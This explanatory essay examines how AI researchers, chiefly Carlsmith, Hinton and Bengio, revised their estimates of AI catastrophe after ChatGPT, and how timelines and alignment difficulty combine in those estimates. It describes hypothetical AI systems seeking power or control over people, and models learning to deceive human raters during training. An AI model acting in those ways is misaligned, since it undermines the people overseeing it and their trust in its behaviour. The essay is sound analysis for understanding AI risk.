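# Shorter timelines or harder alignment: what changed in AI researchers' risk estimates after ChatGPT

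## How arrival dates and alignment difficulty combine into one risk estimate

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is an AI system trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) credits it with the fastest growth of any technology product up to that time. OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, in March 2023. Over the next few years many AI researchers said publicly that they had become more worried about AI, and some said they had become less worried.

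A risk estimate can rest on a judgement about timelines or about alignment difficulty. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Sometimes it is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and alignment difficulty is how much work it will take to align very capable AI, regardless of when it arrives. A researcher who tried GPT-4 in 2023 might have concluded that AGI was closer than it had seemed, that systems of this kind were easier to steer than expected, or both. Each conclusion would be an update, a change in a stated belief in response to evidence or argument.

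The most often quoted number is p(doom), which is shorthand for the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). People who quote it usually mean human extinction or something comparably bad, but they often don't give a date or say whether they are assuming that somebody builds the dangerous AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named three public estimates in the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*: 10% by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, 5% by 2100 from a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a median of 5% with no target date from a 2017 expert survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The two 5% figures are not directly comparable, because only one has a date. The time horizon also affects how much people disagree.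 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who worried about AI and forecasters who did not, the gap between the groups shrank as the time horizon grew.

Two narrower quantities are easier to reason about. Risk by a date is the probability of an AI catastrophe before a particular year. Risk given arrival is the probability of a catastrophe if very capable AI exists.

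### Risk by a date

A single multiplication connects them:

risk by a date = chance of arrival by that date × risk given arrival

This simplified rule counts a catastrophe under the year in which the AI arrives, even if the harm takes some years to unfold, and ignores catastrophes in futures where the AI never arrives. The full rule adds a second product for those futures. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculates such a sum for a person who gives 80% to a future model being alarmingly clever, 50% to doom if it is, and 10% to doom if it is not. That person's p(doom) is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. In the example below, the second product is zero.

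Before ChatGPT, a hypothetical researcher gave a 30% chance that very capable AI would arrive by 2040 and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it did. After seeing rapid progress and some encouraging results on alignment, the researcher changes these estimates to 70% and 25%. In both cases, the researcher gives a 95% chance that such AI will arrive eventually and assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether it arrives early or late.

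| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 30% | 70% |
| Risk given arrival | 40% | 25% |
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 | 12% | 17.5% |
| Catastrophe from AI that arrives after 2040 | 26% | 6.25% |
| Catastrophe at any date | 38% | 23.75% |

The researcher's estimate of the risk by 2040 rose by nearly half, while their estimate of the risk at any date fell by more than a third, from 38% to about 24%. A newspaper could use these figures to support a headline of either "more worried" or "less worried" for the same interview. This problem can be called conflation, where someone reports a change in risk and the reader can't tell whether the timeline, the difficulty or both changed.

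How much of the 5.5-point rise came from the nearer date depends on whether the timeline or the difficulty changes first in the calculation. Here, the risk given arrival stands in for difficulty. If the timeline changes first, the risk rises 16 points, from 12% to 28% (70% × 40%), and the easier problem then subtracts 10.5, giving 17.5%. If the difficulty changes first, the risk falls 4.5 points, from 12% to 7.5% (30% × 25%), and the nearer date then adds 10, again giving 17.5%.

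The disagreement can be shown with a rectangle whose width is the chance of arrival, whose height is the risk given arrival, and whose area is the risk by 2040. Widening a tall rectangle adds more area than widening a short one. The two accounts differ by 6 points, which is the area of the corner where the changes overlap (40 points of width times 15 points of height), and the arithmetic doesn't assign that corner to either cause. Splitting it evenly gives +13 points for the timeline and −7.5 for the difficulty, but an even split is a convention. A researcher who says "most of my update was timelines" is therefore making a less precise claim than it seems. In either order, though, the nearer date raised the risk and the easier problem lowered it.

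There is also a limit to how far a risk estimate can rise just because arrival becomes more likely. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. When the boat passes that point without a sign, the risk rises to 10%, as the passenger could have predicted it probably would. It can't rise further on that evidence, because the passenger has learned nothing about the waterfall's size. In the same way, becoming certain of arrival before 2040 could raise the imaginary researcher's estimate from 12% to at most 40%. To reach 60%, the researcher would also have to raise their estimate of the risk given arrival.

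In another of Grace's examples, an afternoon drive has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The estimated risk of an accident that day also rises slightly as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels, then falls as the drive goes safely. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI follow the same pattern, so that people who expect AGI within decades, and think it will probably go well, should expect to become somewhat more worried before they become less so. In these examples, the estimates rise even though nobody has learned that the danger is worse than they thought.

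### Work needed and time available

Risk given arrival makes a poor measure of difficulty, because it already has the date inside it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the underlying point simply. Work on safety takes time, and developers who lack enough of it before the next stage of AI will fail. Written as a second formula:

chance of failure = chance that the years of work needed exceed the years available

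Suppose a person thinks alignment will take between 0 and 40 years of work, with every length in that range equally likely, and expects very capable AI in 30 years. Failure then happens only if alignment takes more than 30 years, and the chance of that is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Now suppose the person concludes from new results that alignment will take between 0 and 20 years, again with every length equally likely, and from new models that very capable AI is only 5 years away. Failure now happens if alignment takes more than 5 years, and the chance of that is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The person's risk estimate has tripled, even though they now expect alignment to take half as much work.

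| | 30 years available | 5 years available |
|---|---|---|
| Need between 0 and 40 years | 25% | 87.5% |
| Need between 0 and 20 years | 0% | 75% |

With 5 years left, halving the need lowers the chance of failure from 87.5% to 75%, which is not enough to make up for the 25 lost years. In this model, the chance of failure depends on the ratio of the need to the time available. If the time available had also halved, to 15 years, the chance of failure would have stayed at 25%.

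This is a problem for anyone who uses the first formula to infer how hard alignment is. Suppose a person always puts the need between 0 and 40 years, but is unsure whether AI will arrive in 5 years or in 30. If they give the early date a 20% chance, their risk given arrival is 0.2 × 87.5% + 0.8 × 25%, or 37.5%. If they then raise the early date to 60%, it becomes 62.5%. The person has learned nothing about alignment, but a listener who heard only that their risk given arrival had risen by 25 points would naturally suppose that alignment had turned out harder. The ceiling from the river example also fails here, because a change of date alone raises the second number along with the first.

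If someone's expected arrival date moves closer but their estimate of risk given arrival falls, as the imaginary researcher's did, something must have outweighed the lost time, and the obvious candidate is an easier alignment problem. If the estimate rises instead, that is much weaker evidence about difficulty, because the lost time alone could explain it.

The number of years until AI arrives is a crude measure of how much alignment research can be done first. More gets done in a year when many people work on alignment than in a year when few do, and AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves. Carlsmith considers this AI labor important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, though he adds that the time available still matters when AIs do most of the work. People can also create more time. A company with a lead over its rivals can slow down and use the lead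 to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and governments can require everybody to slow down. A forecast that AI will arrive in five years therefore includes a guess about whether companies and governments will choose to slow down.

Even if researchers solve alignment in time, some developers may choose a risky system because it costs less or performs better than a safe one. The second formula leaves this out because it covers only failures caused by a shortage of time. A fuller estimate needs separate terms for incentives and for what happens after deployment.

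### An earlier estimate with separate terms

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made such an estimate before ChatGPT. He estimated how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity against its wishes by 2070, and he broke the path to that outcome into six premises. He considered what he called APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to foresee how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

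| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
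| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 covers the timeline. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on several investigations at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number. Premise 3 covers the difficulty of alignment. The other four concern money, caution and the strength of humanity's response, so a person's p(doom) can change even if their views on timelines and alignment difficulty stay the same.

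Carlsmith was divided on premise 3, to which he gave 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, particularly with methods like today's machine learning, in which developers select systems for measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he could imagine developers managing that by training hard against visible power-seeking, limiting what the system can do, and testing it before release. The premise is also comparative, so even if safe systems were hard to build, it would fail if the unsafe alternatives were plainly unattractive. It therefore depends largely on whether a system could pass for safer than it is, which Carlsmith thought was a possible but fairly specific scenario.

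Carlsmith separates the arrival date from alignment difficulty about as cleanly as one could hope for in a forecast of this kind, but his estimate of the difficulty still depends on the date. He explains his 40% for premise 3 partly by remarking that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Someone who expected APS systems within ten years but otherwise agreed with him should therefore raise the probability of premise 3 as well as premise 1.

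Later writers kept the division but loosened the wording. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches premise 1 with a claim labelled "Timelines", that the relevant systems will exist in the not-too-distant future, and premise 3 with one labelled "Misalignment", that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals. The Timelines claim omits the year 2070, and the Misalignment claim omits the comparison of how hard the two kinds of system are to build. One can therefore accept the Misalignment claim while holding almost any view of how hard alignment is.

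Some readers objected to multiplying premises. One commenter on the draft pointed out that 5% amounts to about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed to him like a lot. He suspected a known bias, in which people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a smaller product whatever the truth. Another commenter replied that good forecasters often break questions down this way because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Carlsmith acknowledged the bias and a second one, that people may fail to picture the earlier premises as really true when they judge the later ones. But he answered that forecasting the conclusion in one step can hide how many things have to happen first. As a check, he reduced the chain to three premises, with 65% for arrival, 35% for difficulty and 20% for a catastrophe following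 from both, and again got roughly 5%. The objection affects the total more than the separation of arrival from difficulty, since a reader can still see which number concerns the date even if every number is too low.

Carlsmith was unsure of the total. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs produced estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. ChatGPT came out six months later, so it cannot have caused the increase.

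Carlsmith did not say in the note which premise had changed, but the table narrows it down. Premises 2 to 6 multiply to about 8%, so even complete certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised his 5% estimate only to 8%. A nearer date therefore cannot on its own explain a figure above 10%, unless the shortage of time also raised premise 3. His 2023 essay strongly suggests that his estimate of the risk given arrival rose. He wrote that soon after publishing the 5% estimate he had noticed what it implied: if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. On reflection, he expected to be much less calm about machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. He did not say whether he now thought alignment was harder, and a change in any of premises 2 to 6 could have raised the 8%.

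It is also unclear whether Carlsmith was responding to evidence. A consistent forecaster should see at most a 50% chance that one of their probabilities will later double, since otherwise it should already be higher. Carlsmith's more than doubled within about a year. He allowed that worrying evidence might have come in during that time, but thought it quite possible that he had simply been wrong, in which case he should say "oops" and correct the figure. He described a similar reaction to the newest language models. He had expected them to improve fast, so they gave him little reason to change his forecasts, but seeing them at work still made him more afraid. A person's p(doom) can evidently rise without any news about dates or difficulty, because they have started to take seriously what they already believed.

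Carlsmith's most recent public figure is harder to interpret. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, without giving a year. Compared with his earlier "more than 10% by 2070", this could mean he had become more worried, less worried or neither. He added that a year of working out the most promising plan he knew for aligning superintelligence had made him more pessimistic, but that remark is more about the difficulty of alignment than about when AI will arrive.

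### The possible combinations

After seeing a new model, a person may expect very capable AI sooner or at the same time as before, and may think alignment is harder, easier or about as hard as before. The table shows how each of these six combinations affects the danger if everything else, including incentives, stays the same.

| | Alignment looks harder | Difficulty unchanged | Alignment looks easier |
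|---|---|---|---|
| **AI looks nearer** | Danger rises for two reasons | Danger rises, because arrival by any early date is likelier and there is less time to prepare | Danger may rise or fall, and may rise by 2040 while falling overall |
| **AI looks no nearer** | Danger rises | Danger stays put, unless the person is correcting an earlier mistake | Danger falls |

Leaving aside corrections of past mistakes, a researcher who says "I have become more worried" could be in four of the six cells, and three of those involve a nearer date. This statement alone is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has found alignment harder. "I have become less worried" is more informative. If the researcher's expected date is the same or nearer, it suggests that they now think alignment is easier, but someone who now expects AI later could also say it without having learned anything about alignment.

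Three questions apply to each of the nine cases below, which run from 2023 to 2026: whether the person changed their predicted arrival date, whether they changed their estimate of alignment difficulty, and whether they, or the press reporting their statement, specified which had changed.

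## Geoffrey Hinton: AI looked nearer and digital minds looked stronger

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, spent half a century working on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. He shared the Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In the spring of 2023, he left Google and began warning the public that AI might wipe out humanity.

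At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He would not completely rule out five years. His earlier range, counted from 2023, began in 2043, so he had probably already moved somewhat from 2070 before the change he described to CBS.

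The interviewer asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100%, and said it was "not inconceivable". He said sensible people would try to develop AI so that this didn't happen, but he worried that the political system needed everybody to be sensible. He had just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them. Hinton gave the shorter timeline and discussed extinction in separate answers, and the worry he named was political. Futurism's *It's not inconceivable* took its headline from the extinction answer and then quoted the shorter timeline, so readers could easily assume that one explained the other.

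The New York Times reported Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May. He spoke to The Spectator the same day, and its article *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* quotes him as saying that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and now saw a significant chance of it. He said AI might overtake people in twenty years or in five. He did not want to give a probability of disaster but, when pressed, offered 50%, on the principle that anyone who understands very little about two alternatives should split the odds evenly. He did not base the figure on an estimate of dates or difficulty.

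### Why he came to think digital learning was stronger

Hinton told the magazine that he changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. ChatGPT had a similar effect on him. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes him testing ChatGPT on his own pun about Fox News and being astonished when it explained the wordplay. He also had a technical argument from his own research.

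For most of his career, Hinton had assumed that the brain was the best learning machine available and that artificial networks would improve as they became more like it. In a 2018 interview with Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that if the brain did not use backpropagation, whatever it did use would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems. Backpropagation is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has many connections, each with a weight, which is a number that sets the connection's strength. One could train the network by changing a single weight slightly, keeping the change if the answers improved, and then moving to the next weight. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the error in the network's answer to calculate how all the weights should change at once. Hinton told Ford that this is a billion times faster for a network with a billion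 weights.

In his last years at Google, Hinton tried to design learning methods that a brain could plausibly run. They worked on small networks, but backpropagation on digital computers always did better as the networks grew. He began to wonder whether his methods were at fault or the digital systems were simply better. He has said this was when he suddenly changed his mind about how long superintelligence would take.

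The argument has two parts. The first is that backpropagation may be a better learning method than the brain's. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton put the systems behind ChatGPT at between half a trillion and a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, according to Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. If it held that much more knowledge with at least a hundred times fewer connections, perhaps it learned more efficiently. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a language model is also trained on vastly more text than a person can read in a lifetime, as Hinton accepts, and that alone could explain much of the difference in knowledge.

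The other part concerns copying. Developers can run many identical copies of a model and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, the system averages these changes, and every copy applies the average:

new weight = old weight − step size × average of the gradients from all copies

A gradient here measures how much the error would grow if a weight increased slightly. Every copy then benefits from data that only one of them saw. This works because the copies are identical, so a change that helps one has the same effect in the others. No two brains have matching connections, so people have to pass on knowledge through language, which carries only a few bytes a second. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people could each learn something and all of them would know it at once. Developers can also save the weights and load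 them onto new hardware, so the knowledge survives the loss of any one machine. However, digital models use more energy than a brain, which runs on about 30 watts.

Hinton's point about copying is better supported than his point about backpropagation, because developers already train models this way. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has made the same argument.

Both parts concern how capable AI can become. Two people who expect AI to match humans in 2040 have good reason to differ about the danger if one thinks progress will then slow because the brain is close to the best possible design, and the other thinks digital systems will go far past it. The argument also shortened Hinton's timeline, because he no longer thought engineers had to discover how the brain learns before they could surpass it. It implies a harder alignment problem only with the further premise that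 control becomes more difficult as the gap in intelligence grows. The ease of copying might help with alignment, since a developer who found a way to correct one copy could apply it to all of them.

### An old doubt about control

Hinton often stated that further premise in 2023. Two days after the news of his departure, he said at a conference that people needed some way to ensure that machines smarter than themselves would still do beneficial things. Finding one in a world where bad actors wanted robot soldiers seemed "very hard" to him, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He expected somebody to give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. Such a system would soon find that gaining control helps with almost any goal. He told Rothman that the research question was how to stop AI from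 ever wanting control, and that "nobody knows the answer".

He also said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother, and that evolution had wired the mother so that she could not bear the baby's crying.

He had said almost the same thing in 2015, when The New Yorker asked him whether people could control an AI. He compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time he expected AI to be more than half a century away, and he feared that governments would use it to terrorize people.

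This makes it unlikely that Hinton discovered in 2023 that alignment was harder than he had thought. In the interviews quoted here, he named no failed method and no experimental result on alignment. Instead, he called himself "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that the machines were getting smarter, in a CNN interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He said he wanted people to worry about how to stop them taking control. This was an old problem that had become urgent. He told The Spectator that until very recently the risks had looked "a long way off".

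Hinton pointed out that a mother and baby differ much less in intelligence than people and future AI would. If he had previously imagined AI only slightly smarter than people, his new view of digital learning would also have made control look harder. But any such change would have followed from his view of how capable AI would become, and he did not report it as a separate finding.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

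In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. News reports presented this as an increase from his earlier figure of 10%. But when asked on air whether he had changed his view, he answered "not really" before giving the range. When another speaker remarked that he was going up, he said "if anything".

He explained the range in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He was inclined to say 50%, because he thought nobody had a clue, but other people thought they had some idea, so he lowered it to 10 to 20%. The number reflects both his uncertainty and other people's opinions, so a small rise in it is weak evidence about either timelines or the difficulty of alignment.

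Speaking to CBS again in April 2025, Hinton said AI had developed "even faster than I thought". He gave a range of 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of arrival in 10 years or less. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called this a significant acceleration from his estimate two years earlier. Whether that is right depends on which of his earlier statements is used for comparison.

| Date of statement | What Hinton said | In calendar years |
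|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
| March 2023, on his earlier view | 20 to 50 years | 2043 to 2073 |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less, perhaps 5 | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Maybe 20 years, maybe 5 | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance by 2035 |

Neither end of Hinton's range was earlier in 2025 than in May 2023, but his emphasis within it had moved from 20 years or less to 10 years or less. The rows also refer to slightly different things, from general-purpose AI to superintelligence.

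Hinton again gave odds of 10 to 20%, this time for AI taking over, and called the figure a "wild guess", according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Taken literally, the same odds with nearer dates would imply that the risk given arrival had fallen. For example, if 15% over 30 years had assumed a 75% chance of arrival, the risk given arrival would be 20%. If arrival within 30 years then became nearly certain, that risk would be about 15%. Hinton never reported becoming more hopeful in that way, so it makes more sense to treat the number as a rough warning. He did name a new source of danger, AI agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions. This concern is about what AI can do, rather than when it will arrive or how hard alignment is.

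At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" by deliberately building systems that want to care for people (Shein, 2025, *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*). He had used the example of a mother and baby since 2015, at first as an exception that showed how rarely the weaker party stays in control, and he now treated it as something to copy. In May 2023 he had said he wished he had a simple solution to push but didn't, so the proposal was a real change. It is weak evidence that he thought alignment had become easier, because he named a goal but had no tested method for reaching it.

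Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that by mid-2026 Hinton still gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. His main complaint was that nobody was putting much effort into making AI systems that care about people, which he said was still possible. He added that competition between companies would tend to produce systems that were not nice to people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that developers of language models are creating interactive fiction, not beings. His objection bears on whether a model can have anything like an instinct to care. It is weaker against the concern about control, because a system that pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it experiences anything.

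Hinton's complaint about effort concerns neglect, and it doesn't imply that alignment needs more work than he had thought.

In October 2026 Hinton began to speak much more urgently about time. He told the Guardian that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings they were creating, in an interview described by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. On a podcast that month he said that regulators might have one or two years left to prepare, and he wanted developers to prove a system safe before release, as drug companies must, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. The table above omits these figures because they are deadlines for preparation, which must come before the AI in question arrives, but they do suggest that he expected trouble sooner. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence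 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of extinction, though people could still do many things to prevent it. Kennedy also reports that Hinton thought AI was close to developing its own successors without human help.

### The headlines and his own words

Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reported Hinton's departure under a headline about regret and the difficulty of stopping bad actors. The headline didn't mention AI timelines or alignment. Bad actors would remain a danger even if alignment were solved, because a system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a malicious one. The quotation behind the headline was accurate, but it covered only one of Hinton's worries, and his regret was milder than it sounded. He consoled himself that somebody else would have done the work, and he told The Spectator the same day that he didn't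 really have regrets.

Three days later, Hamilton's article ran under a headline about Hinton's fear of technology getting smarter than humans, followed by his question, "How do we survive that?" This was close to what he had told MIT Technology Review, which was that he had suddenly changed his view on whether AI would become more intelligent than people and thought it was "very close to it now". He had also asked how people would survive. Hinton combined capability, nearness and danger in that one quotation without indicating how much each had contributed to his alarm, so in this case the conflation was largely his own.

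*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and, separately, that nobody knew how to keep it under control. In the article's headline, the lectures "ring a three-year alarm bell", which could easily lead readers to attribute the three-year figure to Hinton. It came from the other speaker, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who saw a high risk of an AI takeover within that time.

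## Yoshua Bengio: a shorter timeline led to a first close look at control

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, became alarmed in the same months as Hinton and wrote in more detail about how his thinking changed. In August 2023, he described in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how he had come to question the direction of his research. He was partly correcting a BBC headline from that May that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denied saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on bringing something good to society.

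In 2019 Bengio read *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI whose goals differ from their own. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research did more good than harm. He had heard of the risk before reading the book. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he said he had known of it for more than a decade, partly through a student, David Krueger.

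He set the argument aside because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it faced the danger. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

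When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he concluded that the best AI systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than any new design principle. For over two years, he had also been working on a training method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence, and accepted Hinton's argument that digital hardware would take such systems past human level.

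During that winter and spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he called critically important. A 2023 TIME profile described him as spending those months adjusting to how quickly AI could surpass humans. That matches the essay, in which he shortened his timeline first and turned to the safety literature as a result.

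### An unsolved problem and a harder problem

Bengio concluded that the problem of controlling AI was unsolved. This is different from judging alignment harder than he had thought, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a person thinks that aligning very capable AI takes 20 years of work and that researchers have already done 15 of them. After reading the literature, the person finds that researchers have done only 5. The remaining work triples from 5 years to 15, although the person still thinks the whole job takes 20. A second person starts with the same estimates and is right about the 15 finished years, but sees a promising method fail and raises the total to 30, which also leaves 15 years of work. Both have good reason to worry more, because more work has to fit into the time before such AI arrives, but only the second has learned that the problem itself is harder.

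Bengio's estimate of the risk rose mainly because his timeline shortened. In an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) recalled telling himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would necessarily find fixes in time. While he believed that, he didn't need to estimate how hard the problem was. Once he thought human-level AI might be five years away, he had to check how the work was going, and he found that nobody had a solution. He did not report being surprised by how neural networks behave. He told 80,000 Hours that he had known they were "by construction, very difficult to control", especially when developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system as it learns by trial and error.

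His reading may still have somewhat changed how hard he thought alignment was. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, Bengio wrote that over a decade of alignment research had produced few reassuring results. A decade of effort without success is some evidence that a problem is hard, though it is weaker evidence if few people were trying, and Carlsmith considered alignment researchers scarce. Bengio also wrote that it was very difficult to specify an objective that captures what people want, and mentioned arguments that nobody may ever come close to doing it perfectly. He was describing alignment as hard, but we can't tell from these remarks whether he thought it was harder than before, because he gave no earlier rating. He was also still new to the subject. About a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he said he had since learned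 a lot more about it.

### Fine-tuning and AutoGPT

Two technical remarks in the August essay might seem to support the stronger claim that language models themselves had made alignment harder. In one, Bengio pointed out that prompting or fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples) could turn an apparently harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost, with very little data and less technical skill than before.

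This is mainly a point about misuse, since the retrained model does what its user intends. But it no longer does what its developers intended, so cheap fine-tuning also makes alignment harder to preserve once they no longer control the model. Bengio's own conclusion was about misuse. He wrote that bad actors could exploit such models against democracy, public safety and national security.

The other remark concerns AutoGPT, a program that turned OpenAI's chatbot into an agent that could pursue goals on the internet. It bears more directly on alignment, because one way to avoid that problem is to build only systems without goals. In the FAQ, Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles, which only answer questions, and that these would be useful and safe. But he added that somebody could easily write a program that asks the oracle how to achieve a goal and then carries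 out the answer, as AutoGPT did with ChatGPT. A method for building a safe system would therefore not be enough, and society would also need a way to stop people from ignoring it. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, that worry concerns incentives and deployment more than the difficulty of building a safe system.

In the FAQ, Bengio made one criticism of how developers train language models. He wrote that when they use reinforcement learning based on human ratings, the model tries to please and convince the raters, and may learn to deceive them. This was the closest he came to saying that the methods behind ChatGPT had added to the problem. He gave it as one example of how hard it is to get any system to do what people mean. Another was corporations that find loopholes in the law.

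Language models had also removed one of Bengio's old reasons for thinking safety work was premature. He now had a working hypothesis that superhuman AI would look like today's networks with better reasoning added, and he noted that researchers had a lot of experience with such networks. They could at least run experiments on them. If anything, this made alignment easier to work on, though Bengio did not draw that conclusion.

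### Four probabilities in the FAQ

Bengio thought people would judge the risk better if they estimated a series of well-defined events before estimating the catastrophe itself. In the FAQ, he therefore asks experts for the probabilities of four statements, all of which assume no relevant changes in society or regulation. "Superhuman" here means outperforming people on a vast array of tasks.

| | Statement | What the probability mainly reflects |
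|---|---|---|
| A | Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford | Timeline and cost |
| B | If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic | Misuse |
| C | If A is true, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | Alignment difficulty and human carelessness |
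| D | If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe | Strength of defences |

If each letter stands for the probability of its statement, then:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that nobody misuses the AI is 1 − B, and the chance that nobody makes it dangerously misaligned is 1 − C. If the two are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that neither happens, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the middle part. The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

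Only A contains a date. The FAQ also records how far Bengio's own date had moved, from 20 to 100 years before ChatGPT to 5 to 20 years after GPT-4. On the old range, A is close to zero, and so is the whole product, however hard alignment may be. Someone who held that view had little reason to work out C. On the new range, if every year between 5 and 20 is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 10 years is about a third, and the other three probabilities suddenly matter. (The FAQ attaches 95% confidence to this range and applies it to superhuman AI, whereas the essay seven weeks later attaches 90% and applies it to human-level AI.)

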